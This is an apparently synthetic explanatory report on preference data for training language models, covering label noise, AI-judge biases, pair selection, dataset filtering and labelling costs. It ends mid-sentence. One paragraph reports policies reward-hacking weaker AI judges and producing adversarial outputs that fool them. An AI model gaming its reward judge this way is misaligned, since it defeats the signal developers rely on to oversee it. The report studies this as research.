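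One remedy for the plateau in self-rewarding training uses the original model's answers as the rejected ones when they are worse than the current model's. It also trains a temporary, more advanced version of the model and uses its answers as the preferred ones when they score higher. With about the same computation, this method reached a 29.4% win rate on an AI-judged benchmark, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The model still judged its own answers, so the earlier plateau came from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers and not from a lack of information.

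### Random mistakes average out

The second kind of ceiling can appear even when every label is new to the policy. More labels from an AI labeller show more exactly what the labeller prefers, but the extra precision does not help if people prefer something else.

Random mistakes cause no such problem. Suppose that a reward model has to learn whether people prefer answers with a worked example. Count each label as +1 if the answer with the example wins and −1 if it loses, and let m be the average over correct labels. If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, the average becomes

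(1 − ε)m − εm = (1 − 2ε)m.

As long as ε is below one half, the average still points the right way, but it is smaller. The chance variation in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To make the smaller average stand out from chance as clearly as before, the developer therefore needs about

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels. The factor is 1.6 when 10% of labels flip, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels are coin tosses, and no number of them is enough. The formula is an approximation that works best when the preference is weak, since a strong one is easy to detect anyway.

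Lee and colleagues' best labeller disagreed with people on 22 in 100 confident pairs of summaries. If all the disagreements at that rate are random flips, the factor is 1/0.56², or about 3.2, so roughly 32,000 of these labels would be as useful as 10,000 correct ones.

### Systematic mistakes do not

Suppose instead that all 22 disagreements come from a preference for length. People prefer the longer answer in 50 pairs and the shorter one in the other 50. The labeller agrees with them on the first 50 but picks the longer answer in 22 of the rest, so it prefers the longer answer in 72 pairs out of 100. With 10,000 pairs, a developer would measure this preference as 72%, give or take about one point. A million pairs would make the estimate more precise, but would not move it towards the 50% that people's labels would give.

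If AI labelers chose the longer answer 72% of the time, a reward model that looked only at length would learn to give that answer a bonus of log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. With human labels, it would learn no bonus. The policy trained on the AI labels would then learn to write longer answers, and more of those labels would only make the estimate of the bonus more precise. The reward model's accuracy on a test with human labels would level off early, much as it did after about 5,000 AI labels in the first version of Lee and colleagues' study.

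Small biases also matter more as a dataset grows. The expected squared error of an average is

bias² + variance / n.

For a preference near 50%, the variance of a single label is about 0.25, so chance contributes about 0.25/n to the mean squared error of an average over n labels. A bias of two percentage points adds 0.0004 however many labels are collected, which is more than chance contributes once n passes about 625. A bias that is too small to notice in a few hundred labels can therefore cause most of the error when there are a hundred thousand.

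Real labellers make both kinds of mistakes, and some of the 22 disagreements were probably the human annotator's mistakes. One result suggests that the AI labeller's mistakes were not mostly random. Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning for each pair and averaged the verdicts. This should cancel out random mistakes, but agreement with people fell. The evidence is weak because the sampled reasoning may also have been worse.

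Whether a bias averages out can depend on how the developer collects labels. If a labeller favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order turns a systematic error into a random one. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because the labeller favours the longer answer in either position.

### How biased are AI judges?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 kinds of bias in 18 AI judges, seven of them reward models. They started with pairs of answers that people had labelled. For some biases, a language model rewrote the pairs, adding an irrelevant feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. For others, the researchers changed the order of the answers or told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse one. For most biases, a stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better.

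The main measure is the share of originally correct judgements that become wrong after the change. Leaving out the pairs that a judge initially got wrong helps to separate bias from inability. The table gives this percentage for several judges, along with their accuracy before the change. The overall figures for the last two judges, which are reward models, cover only nine kinds of bias, because the others do not apply to a model that scores one answer at a time.

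| Judge | Accuracy before the change | All biases | Length | Formatting | Majority opinion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 83.0 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 | – | – |
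| RewardBench 2 model, Llama 8B Instruct | 83.1 | 23.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – | – |

The two reward models are equally accurate on the original pairs, but one is about twice as easy to mislead. Comparing their accuracy alone would not reveal this, and a policy trained against the more easily misled model would have more flaws to exploit.

These figures probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because some of their verdicts also changed from wrong to right, which a bias towards the worse answer should not cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, so its mistakes clearly lean one way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, so many of its changes may be random, or may have happened because the rewriting made some pairs easier to judge. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.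 The tests are also deliberately adversarial, so the figures measure how easily a judge can be misled, not how often ordinary pairs mislead it.

### When the labeller shares the policy's blind spots

Self-labelling depends on a model detecting faults that it would not avoid when writing an answer itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this ability by using a language model to plant errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, such as reversing a condition in code or leaving out a vital detail. Other models then revised the 2,000 faulty answers, either unaided or with simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the error.

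Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback raised the much smaller Qwen3-8B's rate by more than 30 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash then chose between pairs of Qwen's answers in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. It picked the correct version 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix.

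Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly in 72% of cases where it could not have fixed the error alone, so judging was easier than answering. But its judgement was worst where the policy had most to learn. This may be partly because errors that are hard to fix are also hard for any judge to see. A more capable judge was still more accurate. On the pairs where Qwen had fixed the error only with feedback, Qwen chose the right version 67.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 81%.

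The stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also often failed to favor corrected answers. When Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix an error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of pairs. Answers written without feedback contained more changes to style, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues think led the judge to prefer them. In real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of pairs. This result is much less reliable because another AI model decided which answers had dealt with the user's complaint, and its decisions agreed poorly with human checks on this data.

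The study also found that outside feedback helped even when a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, without saying where or why. The share of errors fixed rose by 3.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.3 for Qwen. The simulated user always knew that there was an error, so complaints from real users would probably help less.

### Signals that raise the ceiling

An outside signal raises the ceiling only for the kind of mistake it can detect. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data a model generates alone from data it finds in existing documents or gets by acting in an environment, for example by running code. A test can expose a bug that both the policy and the labeller missed. A proof checker can reject an invalid step, however convincing it sounds, but neither tool can detect that an explanation is too long for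 its reader.

Retrieved facts help where a labeller's memory is incomplete or out of date. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact that a model had already learned, the model began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A labeller in this state could not reliably prefer the current answer. A recent document to check against would supply the missing information.

New questions can help even without new labels. Wang, Li and colleagues added questions from public mathematics collections to their self-training loop and discarded the published solutions. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The outside questions probably required skills that the model's own questions no longer required.

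The outside share of the data can also shrink over time. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues describe, each round mixes some outside data with the model's own, and the original error shrinks by the outside share. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error left after 99 rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100,

even though outside data makes up only 1% of the last round. But if the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains however many rounds follow. This calculation assumes that the outside data is accurate and that training adds no new errors, so real systems would need more.

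People have to provide the outside signal for tone, clarity and other matters of taste, whether as labels, written principles or complaints in ordinary conversation. A fairly small number of human labels may be enough to correct an AI labeller's bias without replacing the labeller.

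## What raises the quality of preference data?

Developers can improve preference data by using a better labeller, choosing more informative pairs, or removing pairs whose labels are probably wrong. For training policies, choosing more informative pairs has produced the largest reductions in the number of pairs needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained better policies on 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs than on 60,000 random ones. For reward models, some of the strongest results come from filtering tens of millions of public pairs.

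### Larger labellers and better prompts

Lee and colleagues found that the AI labeller's size affected its agreement with people more than anything else they changed. On pairs of summaries, the small version of PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7% of the time, the medium version 73.8% and the large version 78.0%. The labeller is used only before policy training begins, so a developer can often afford a large one.

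Part of the gap probably comes from position bias, which was much stronger in the small model than in the large one. The medium model chose the same position in both orders in 21% of pairs, only slightly more often than the large one. The direction of the bias also changed with size. When the large model chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first in 94% of cases, while the medium and small models chose the second in 91% and 99%. A fixed correction for one model could therefore make another worse. Judging both orders and averaging works whichever position a model favours, but it cannot recover a judgement that the labeller never made. If a labeller gives the first position 80% in one order and 90% in the other, the average label is [0.45, 0.55], which is almost no preference.

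Better prompts helped less, and the best one depended on the task:

- On summaries, asking for written reasoning before the verdict raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%.
- On helpfulness, reasoning raised agreement from 67.8% to 69.1%, but the gain vanished when the prompt also had detailed instructions.
- On harmlessness, two solved examples worked best, raising agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

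Solved examples lowered agreement on the other two tasks, and including eight examples cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each test used only 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. A developer would do better to test a few prompts on human-labelled pairs from their own task than to copy a prompt from another project.

### Two more points of agreement

A small improvement in the labels can noticeably improve the trained policy. In one test, Lee and colleagues varied only the labeller's prompt. Labels from the basic prompt agreed with people's 76.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the prompt with detailed instructions and reasoning. The policy trained on the second set of labels won 59% of comparisons with the first, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

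The better policy had the less accurate reward model, so a developer choosing by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse policy. Choosing by labeller agreement would have given the better policy, but that could be luck because there were only two policies.

Benchmarks for reward models have a similar problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently rise as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90. Accuracy can identify a bad reward model, but choosing between two good ones probably requires training a policy with each.

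### Judges that reason longer or use rubrics

Recent AI labellers can reason at much greater length than PaLM 2 did. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 86.2% at its highest. The score rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on logic-style reasoning questions and from 83.3% to 100% on coding, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions, presumably because thinking for longer does not supply a missing fact.

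Reasoning may also make a judge harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies against small Qwen3 judges on tasks with no checkable answer, then graded the policies with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Every policy eventually earned almost the maximum reward from the judge that trained it. Policies trained against judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking, earning high rewards for answers that the larger judge scored poorly. With reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that such sudden gains come partly from adversarial outputs, which are answers that fool judges.

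A rubric replaces the single question of which answer is better with several written criteria. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues use scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average wins. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that uses rubrics, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 77.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model trained on plain comparisons scored 84.1, so a rubric isn't essential for high accuracy. A rubric's clearer advantage is that people can read and correct the criteria.

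Labels can also record how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* infers this from how quickly a person chose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Some people are always slow, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's choices. It then trains the reward model to score the answers further apart when the choice was faster. In simulations, this method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times would probably be noisier.

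### How much wrong labels hurt

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) estimate in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20% to 40% of the pairs used in preference training have the wrong label. To measure how much wrong labels harm training, they treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, grouped them into four pairs, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and trained the 770-million-parameter model on the pairs with DPO.

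The damage grew faster as the labels got worse. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more points of error lowered the win rate over the supervised baseline by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly fits the earlier formula for random flips, in which the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% requires 1.8 times as many labels, while raising it from 35% to 45% requires nine times as many. The trained policy still beat the baseline with 45% of labels wrong, but did slightly worse than the baseline at 50%.

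The researchers tried three kinds of error: label flips that were equally likely on every pair, mistakes that were more likely when the answers were close in quality, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. None of them systematically favoured a feature such as length, so this result does not show that systematic errors do as little harm.

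Stronger regularisation did not help, since raising the KL penalty made no difference or made results worse, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) clearly hurt. Filtering worked better. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs whose gap in true reward was large enough for the better answer to win at least 80% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. This discarded more than half the data but still improved the policies when errors were concentrated on close pairs or came from noisy scores. It did not help with uniform flips, which are as common among easy pairs as among close ones. Very strict filtering hurt in every case because too little data remained.

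Errors in real datasets seem to be the kind that filtering can reduce. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds wrong labels throughout public preference datasets, whatever their source, and notes that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. But filtering would also remove many of the hardest prompts. And a developer doesn't have the true rewards that the 2024 experiment used to measure the gap, so a real filter would make more mistakes.

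Later work suggests that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels replaced by random ones, and 75.7% with half replaced. Random labels are often correct by chance, so replacing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong. Reward models in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues also kept improving with more pairs when a third of the labels were wrong.

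### Why a correctly labelled pair can teach little

If two answers are almost equally good, even an honest annotator's choice between them is close to random. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer whose reward is higher by 0.2 wins only 55% of the time, while one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. But a pair with a large gap is of little use if the reward model already ranks it correctly and with confidence, because training on it barely changes the model's scores. Comparisons between clumsy answers also become less relevant once the policy writes fluently, because they give little information about how to rank the answers it now produces.

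In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the number of pairs a reward model needs depends on the data's margin and connectivity. The margin is the size of the score gap the model has to learn between two answers. When the margin is wide, small errors do not reverse the ranking. Connectivity measures how well the labelled comparisons cover those the model will later have to make. The experiments below mostly increase the margin, and some lose connectivity as a result.

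### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference between two answers can matter more than how good either one is. The idea was first tested on a trivial feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer, and all the answers used in the tests below had fewer.

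| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model's answers more like the ones it saw. DPO trained it to treat more headings as better, and it ended up making almost every word a heading. This result supports the hypothesis, but also shows how far a policy can overshoot when the two answers in every pair differ in only one way.

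The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 project, taken before its preference training. The project's own preference data uses strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts, scored by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always marked the larger model's answer as better without having a judge read either. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the project's own data. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 57.5.

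Labelling answers by model size worked fairly well. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on them instead gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

A simplified model helps to explain how two weak models can improve a stronger one. Treat each model as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and measure its skill by the cosine of its angle to the correct direction, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Suppose the policy's skill is 0.6 and the two weaker models have skills of 0.5 and 0.3. Copying either could make the policy worse. But preference training moves it towards the better of the two and away from the worse, and the difference between them still points partly the right way, by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The useful part of each step is proportional to

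(a − b)(1 − s²),

where a and b are the skills of the better and worse answering models and s is the policy's. In the example this is 0.128. For a policy with a skill of 0.9 it would be only 0.038, so the benefit shrinks as the policy improves. The rest of the difference consists of the two models' errors. In a space with many dimensions these are almost unrelated to the policy's own errors, so they do little harm if training stops in time.

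Geng and colleagues trained policies on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average quality gap between paired answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the policy worse than before training and less likely to write either answer. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good behaviour.

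These results also complicate the finding by Sharma and colleagues that imitating a strong model usually works at least as well as training on its labels. Here, DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as preferred improved the policy more than imitating the 72-billion-parameter model did. But the policy had already learned from strong answers before the experiment, so imitation probably had less to add.

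### Choosing pairs while collecting them

Always pairing the same two models ignores what the reward model has already learned. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead chooses a pair for each prompt as the data comes in:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer the prompt.
2. A reward model predicts a score for every answer and estimates how uncertain each score is, using many small networks as Asghari and colleagues did.
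3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. An AI judge scores both answers against the four-part rubric, and the higher average wins.
5. The reward model trains on the new pairs together with all the earlier ones, and the process moves on to the next batch of prompts.

The researchers propose two rules for choosing pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap possible given the uncertainty in the scores. Suppose answer A scores 1.0 give or take 0.2, B scores 0.8 give or take 0.9, and C scores −0.5 give or take 0.3. B could be as high as 1.7 and C as low as −0.8, a gap of 2.5, so the rule picks B and C. A rule based only on uncertainty would pick A and B, whose order is the hardest to predict. The other rule, DRTS, randomly draws a plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the one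 with the lowest.

To compare the rules, Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and started every run from the same Tülu 3 model. The table shows gains over that model in percentage points. The policy column gives the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO, and the reward model column gives the gain on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
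|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Both new rules did about as well as judging all 30 answers, or better, but required judging only two. Looking for the two best answers worked badly because the answers in each pair then differed little in quality, which left little to learn from.

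Policies made most of their gains within the first 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without these rules. Random pairs were also much more competitive for reward models, probably because reward models must rank a wide variety of answers.

The pairs from two fixed Qwen models gave the best policies and by far the worst reward models. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety. If every pair comes from the same two models, a reward model may simply learn to recognise the larger model's style. These pairs also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, whereas the new rules stayed near the top with all three methods. The fixed pairing still works well enough with DPO that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used it.

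About half of DRTS's average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge. Without that benchmark, DRTS gained 8.3 points, the Qwen pairs 7.7 and random pairs 3.6, so the advantage over random selection does not depend entirely on an AI judge. The savings apply only to labels, because thirty models still have to answer every prompt. An AI model supplied all the labels, so the rules remain untested with human labellers.

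The poor result for uncertain pairs seems to contradict Asghari and colleagues, who based their best method on uncertainty. But they used the labels to train a reward model, and uncertain pairs were no worse than random ones for that purpose here. DPO learns directly from the contrast between two answers, so it probably depends more on a clear difference in quality.

### How many answers to choose from

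A simpler way to widen the gap is to sample N answers from one model, mark the best as preferred, and pair it with the worst or with a random one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out how N affects what a reward model learns. Let F(A) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than A. When the rejected answer is an independent sample from the same model, the score gap that the reward model learns between A and B is about

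N × log(F(A) / F(B)),

plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. If A is better than 90% of answers and B is better than 60%, each extra candidate adds log(1.5), or about 0.41, to the gap. If B is better than 80%, each adds only 0.12.

But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Both answers come from the worse half of the model's output in a quarter of pairs when N is 2, one in 16 when N is 4, and about one in 65,000 when N is 16. The reward model then learns to recognise excellent answers but has almost no training data for telling poor answers from mediocre ones.

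Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labelled pairs are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test, larger values of N worked better on small datasets, but N = 2 did at least as well from about 8,000 pairs, and at 131,000 pairs it scored up to ten points higher than N = 8. With real prompts and answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 pairs chosen with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs chosen with N = 2. In this test, small values of N matched large ones on larger datasets but never did better.

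Using fewer pairs does not always reduce the work. Those 2,048 pairs required twice as many generated answers, and someone has to find the best of each 16. A knockout tournament would take 15 comparisons over four rounds, not about log₂ N comparisons, or four, as the paper suggests. The 2,048 pairs would therefore need about 31,000 judgements instead of 8,192. The advice makes sense if a labeller can spot the best candidate at a glance, as with images, or if a cheap reward model makes the selection, but less sense if people have to read 16 long answers.

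The formula also suggests which answers to sample. The gap between two answers grows faster when the model often writes answers of intermediate quality. Samples for safety training should therefore include many mediocre answers, because the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable ones. In tests on a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers raised accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On school mathematics, adding more top-scoring solutions also hurt, because the useful comparisons were between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones.

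### Filtering forty million pairs

Public preference data is plentiful but unreliable, so a developer can also start with a large collection and remove the bad pairs. The Skywork researchers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People guided the AI judges, and the judges and reward models then did most of the curation.

In the first stage, people check a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. The pipeline then repeats three steps:

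1. Train a reward model on pairs that AI judges have labelled, and test it on the pairs that people have checked.
2. Look for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model finds difficult. It retrieves eight for each pair that the model ranks wrongly, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair that it ranks correctly with probability p. A correct ranking at 60% confidence therefore brings in four more pairs, and one at 95% brings in one.
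3. Have several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their verdicts.

After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs. In a separate test, giving the AI judges the matched examples improved the reward model by 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues had found that solved examples often made a labeller worse, but they used the same few examples for every pair.

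The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involves no people. A pair stays if the best reward model from the first stage agrees with its existing label. Otherwise, AI judges decide, again with human-checked examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. About 5 million pairs passed because both this model and either the judges or the best reward model agreed with the existing label.

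A reward model can still learn from pairs that it already ranks correctly, because the filter's threshold is only 50% and so keeps pairs that the model ranks correctly by a narrow margin. The greater risk is that the model shares an error with the judges, because the filter would then discard correct labels.

The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered data on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. With filtering, scores rose steadily as data was added, and the largest gains came in the second stage. At least for this collection, then, the poor quality of the added pairs explains why more data had not helped. After training on 1.8% of the filtered mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion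 parameters.

Even the rejected pairs were useful, because a label has only two possible values and reversing a wrong one corrects it. When the researchers added rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on the 26 million kept pairs, averaged 75.2, against 73.8 for the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. It scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks but clearly lower on the two versions of RewardBench. Most of the improvement probably came from the data, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on the same pairs averaged 77.1. A newer base model might explain some of it, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model started from Qwen3 and the earlier model from Llama 3.1.

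The filtered data also seems to have reduced the bias towards style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive formatting, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.0, barely better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 86.5, though the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored only 59.7.

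## What do human and AI labels cost, and when is the cheaper label the better buy?

One published estimate found that an AI label cost about one eleventh as much as a human label in 2023. At late-2026 prices, a small model can produce a label for a few hundredths of a cent, while a frontier model that reasons at length can cost more than a human labeler. Cheaper AI labels are the better buy when their mistakes are mostly random, but if they systematically favor one kind of answer, a modest number of human labels can be more useful than any number of AI labels.

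### The 2023 estimate

Lee and colleagues worked out the price of labelling one pair of Reddit summaries. The labeller's prompt averaged 830 tokens, and the labeller wrote 61 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Each pair went through the model twice, once in each order, so one label cost

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057,

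which they rounded to $0.06. Reading the prompt makes up about 87% of that.

The human price comes from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged between $90 and $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one human label would cost 304 × $0.11/50, or $0.67. For the full dataset of about 92,000 pairs, the AI labels would cost about $5,500 and the human labels about $61,600. The policies trained on the two sets of labels tied on this task, so AI labels would have saved about $56,000 with no visible loss.

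Actual spending from the same year suggests that the AI figure is about right. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) spent about $4,000 on GPT-4's judgements for 100,000 questions, or $0.04 per question, when training small open models to act as judges in *JudgeLM*.

The estimate has an odd feature, which is that PaLM 2 supplied the labels and GPT-4 supplied the price. It also leaves out a good deal. Lee and colleagues mention the cost of training annotators, the difference between crowd and expert pay, and the work of setting up an AI labeller. Other omissions are:

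- **Quality control.** The $0.67 pays for one person's opinion. Three opinions per pair would cost about $2.
- **Prompt design.** Lee and colleagues compared prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. They already had those labels, but buying them at $0.67 would have cost $2,000 to $2,700, almost half as much as the AI labels for the whole dataset at the top of that range.
- **The answers themselves.** Someone has to generate both answers whoever labels them. This cost doesn't change the saving per pair, but it narrows the ratio between the two totals.

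### The same sum at 2026 prices

Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the company's cheapest current model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. At these prices, and with the token counts from 2023, one label costs $0.00023, about 250 times less than with GPT-4. Both companies also offer half-price processing.

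Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The bill depends mostly on how long the model reasons, because reasoning counts as output, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* notes for a related model. According to OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, a typical request costs several times as much with GPT-6 Astra Pro, a setting that reasons for longer, as with standard GPT-6 Astra.

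No standard figure exists for how many tokens a frontier model uses to compare two answers, so the table uses three assumed counts. The highest is a rough inference from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which reports that the model at its highest effort setting takes about 231 seconds to begin its answer and writes 103 tokens per second. That suggests more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The test covered general tasks, and judging two short summaries should take far fewer tokens.

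| Labeller | Output tokens per judgement | Cost per label | Cost of 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 61 | $0.06 | $5,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | 61 | $0.00023 | $21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61 | $0.018 | $1,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2,000 | $0.17 | $16,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 20,000 | $1.61 | $148,000 |
| Person, 2023 | – | $0.67 | $61,600 |

All the AI rows assume 830 input tokens and two judgements per pair, at full price. Newer models may split the same text into a different number of tokens, so small differences in cost between the AI rows mean little. Fable 5.2 would cost as much as the 2023 human price if it used about 8,200 output tokens per judgement, or about twice that many at half price.

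Long instructions have become cheap because a provider can store the part of the prompt that repeats from pair to pair and charge less for reading it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a repeat reading on Claude Fable 5.1 costs 2.5% of the normal input price. At a normal price of $10 per million tokens, a 5,000-token set of guidelines would cost 5 cents per judgement without this discount and about an eighth of a cent with it.

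These prices will soon be out of date. In October 2026, the cheapest model in Anthropic's main list was Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost ten times as much as its successor for both input and output.

### What developers pay people

Much less is public about human labels. Lambert calls their collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says that doing it well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. He puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered in weekly batches over six weeks.

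A usable label costs more than the contract price. Developers use the first weeks to settle the instructions, and Lambert expects them to discard a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. If a developer discarded one of six equal batches, each remaining label would cost 20% more. Lambert also thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data never reaches a final model, sometimes because the team had no pipeline ready to use it. This is a practitioner's impression, but it suggests that a first-time buyer should budget for waste.

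Pay and time per pair vary so much that a single price for human labels is of little use. For example, a person who costs $20 an hour and takes two minutes per pair produces labels at $0.67 each, the same as the 2023 estimate. An expert who costs $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes per pair checking facts or running code produces them at $25 each. A $500,000 contract would buy about 750,000 labels at the lower price or 20,000 at the higher one. In the Skywork experiments, annotators with research tools improved the reward model far more than those making quick judgements, so the most useful human labels probably cost closer to $25 than to $0.67.

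### A break-even rule for random errors

If a fraction ε of labels are wrong at random, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many of them as of correct ones, as the discussion of performance ceilings explained. Multiplying by the price per label gives the cost of learning a given amount from each source. AI labels are the better buy when

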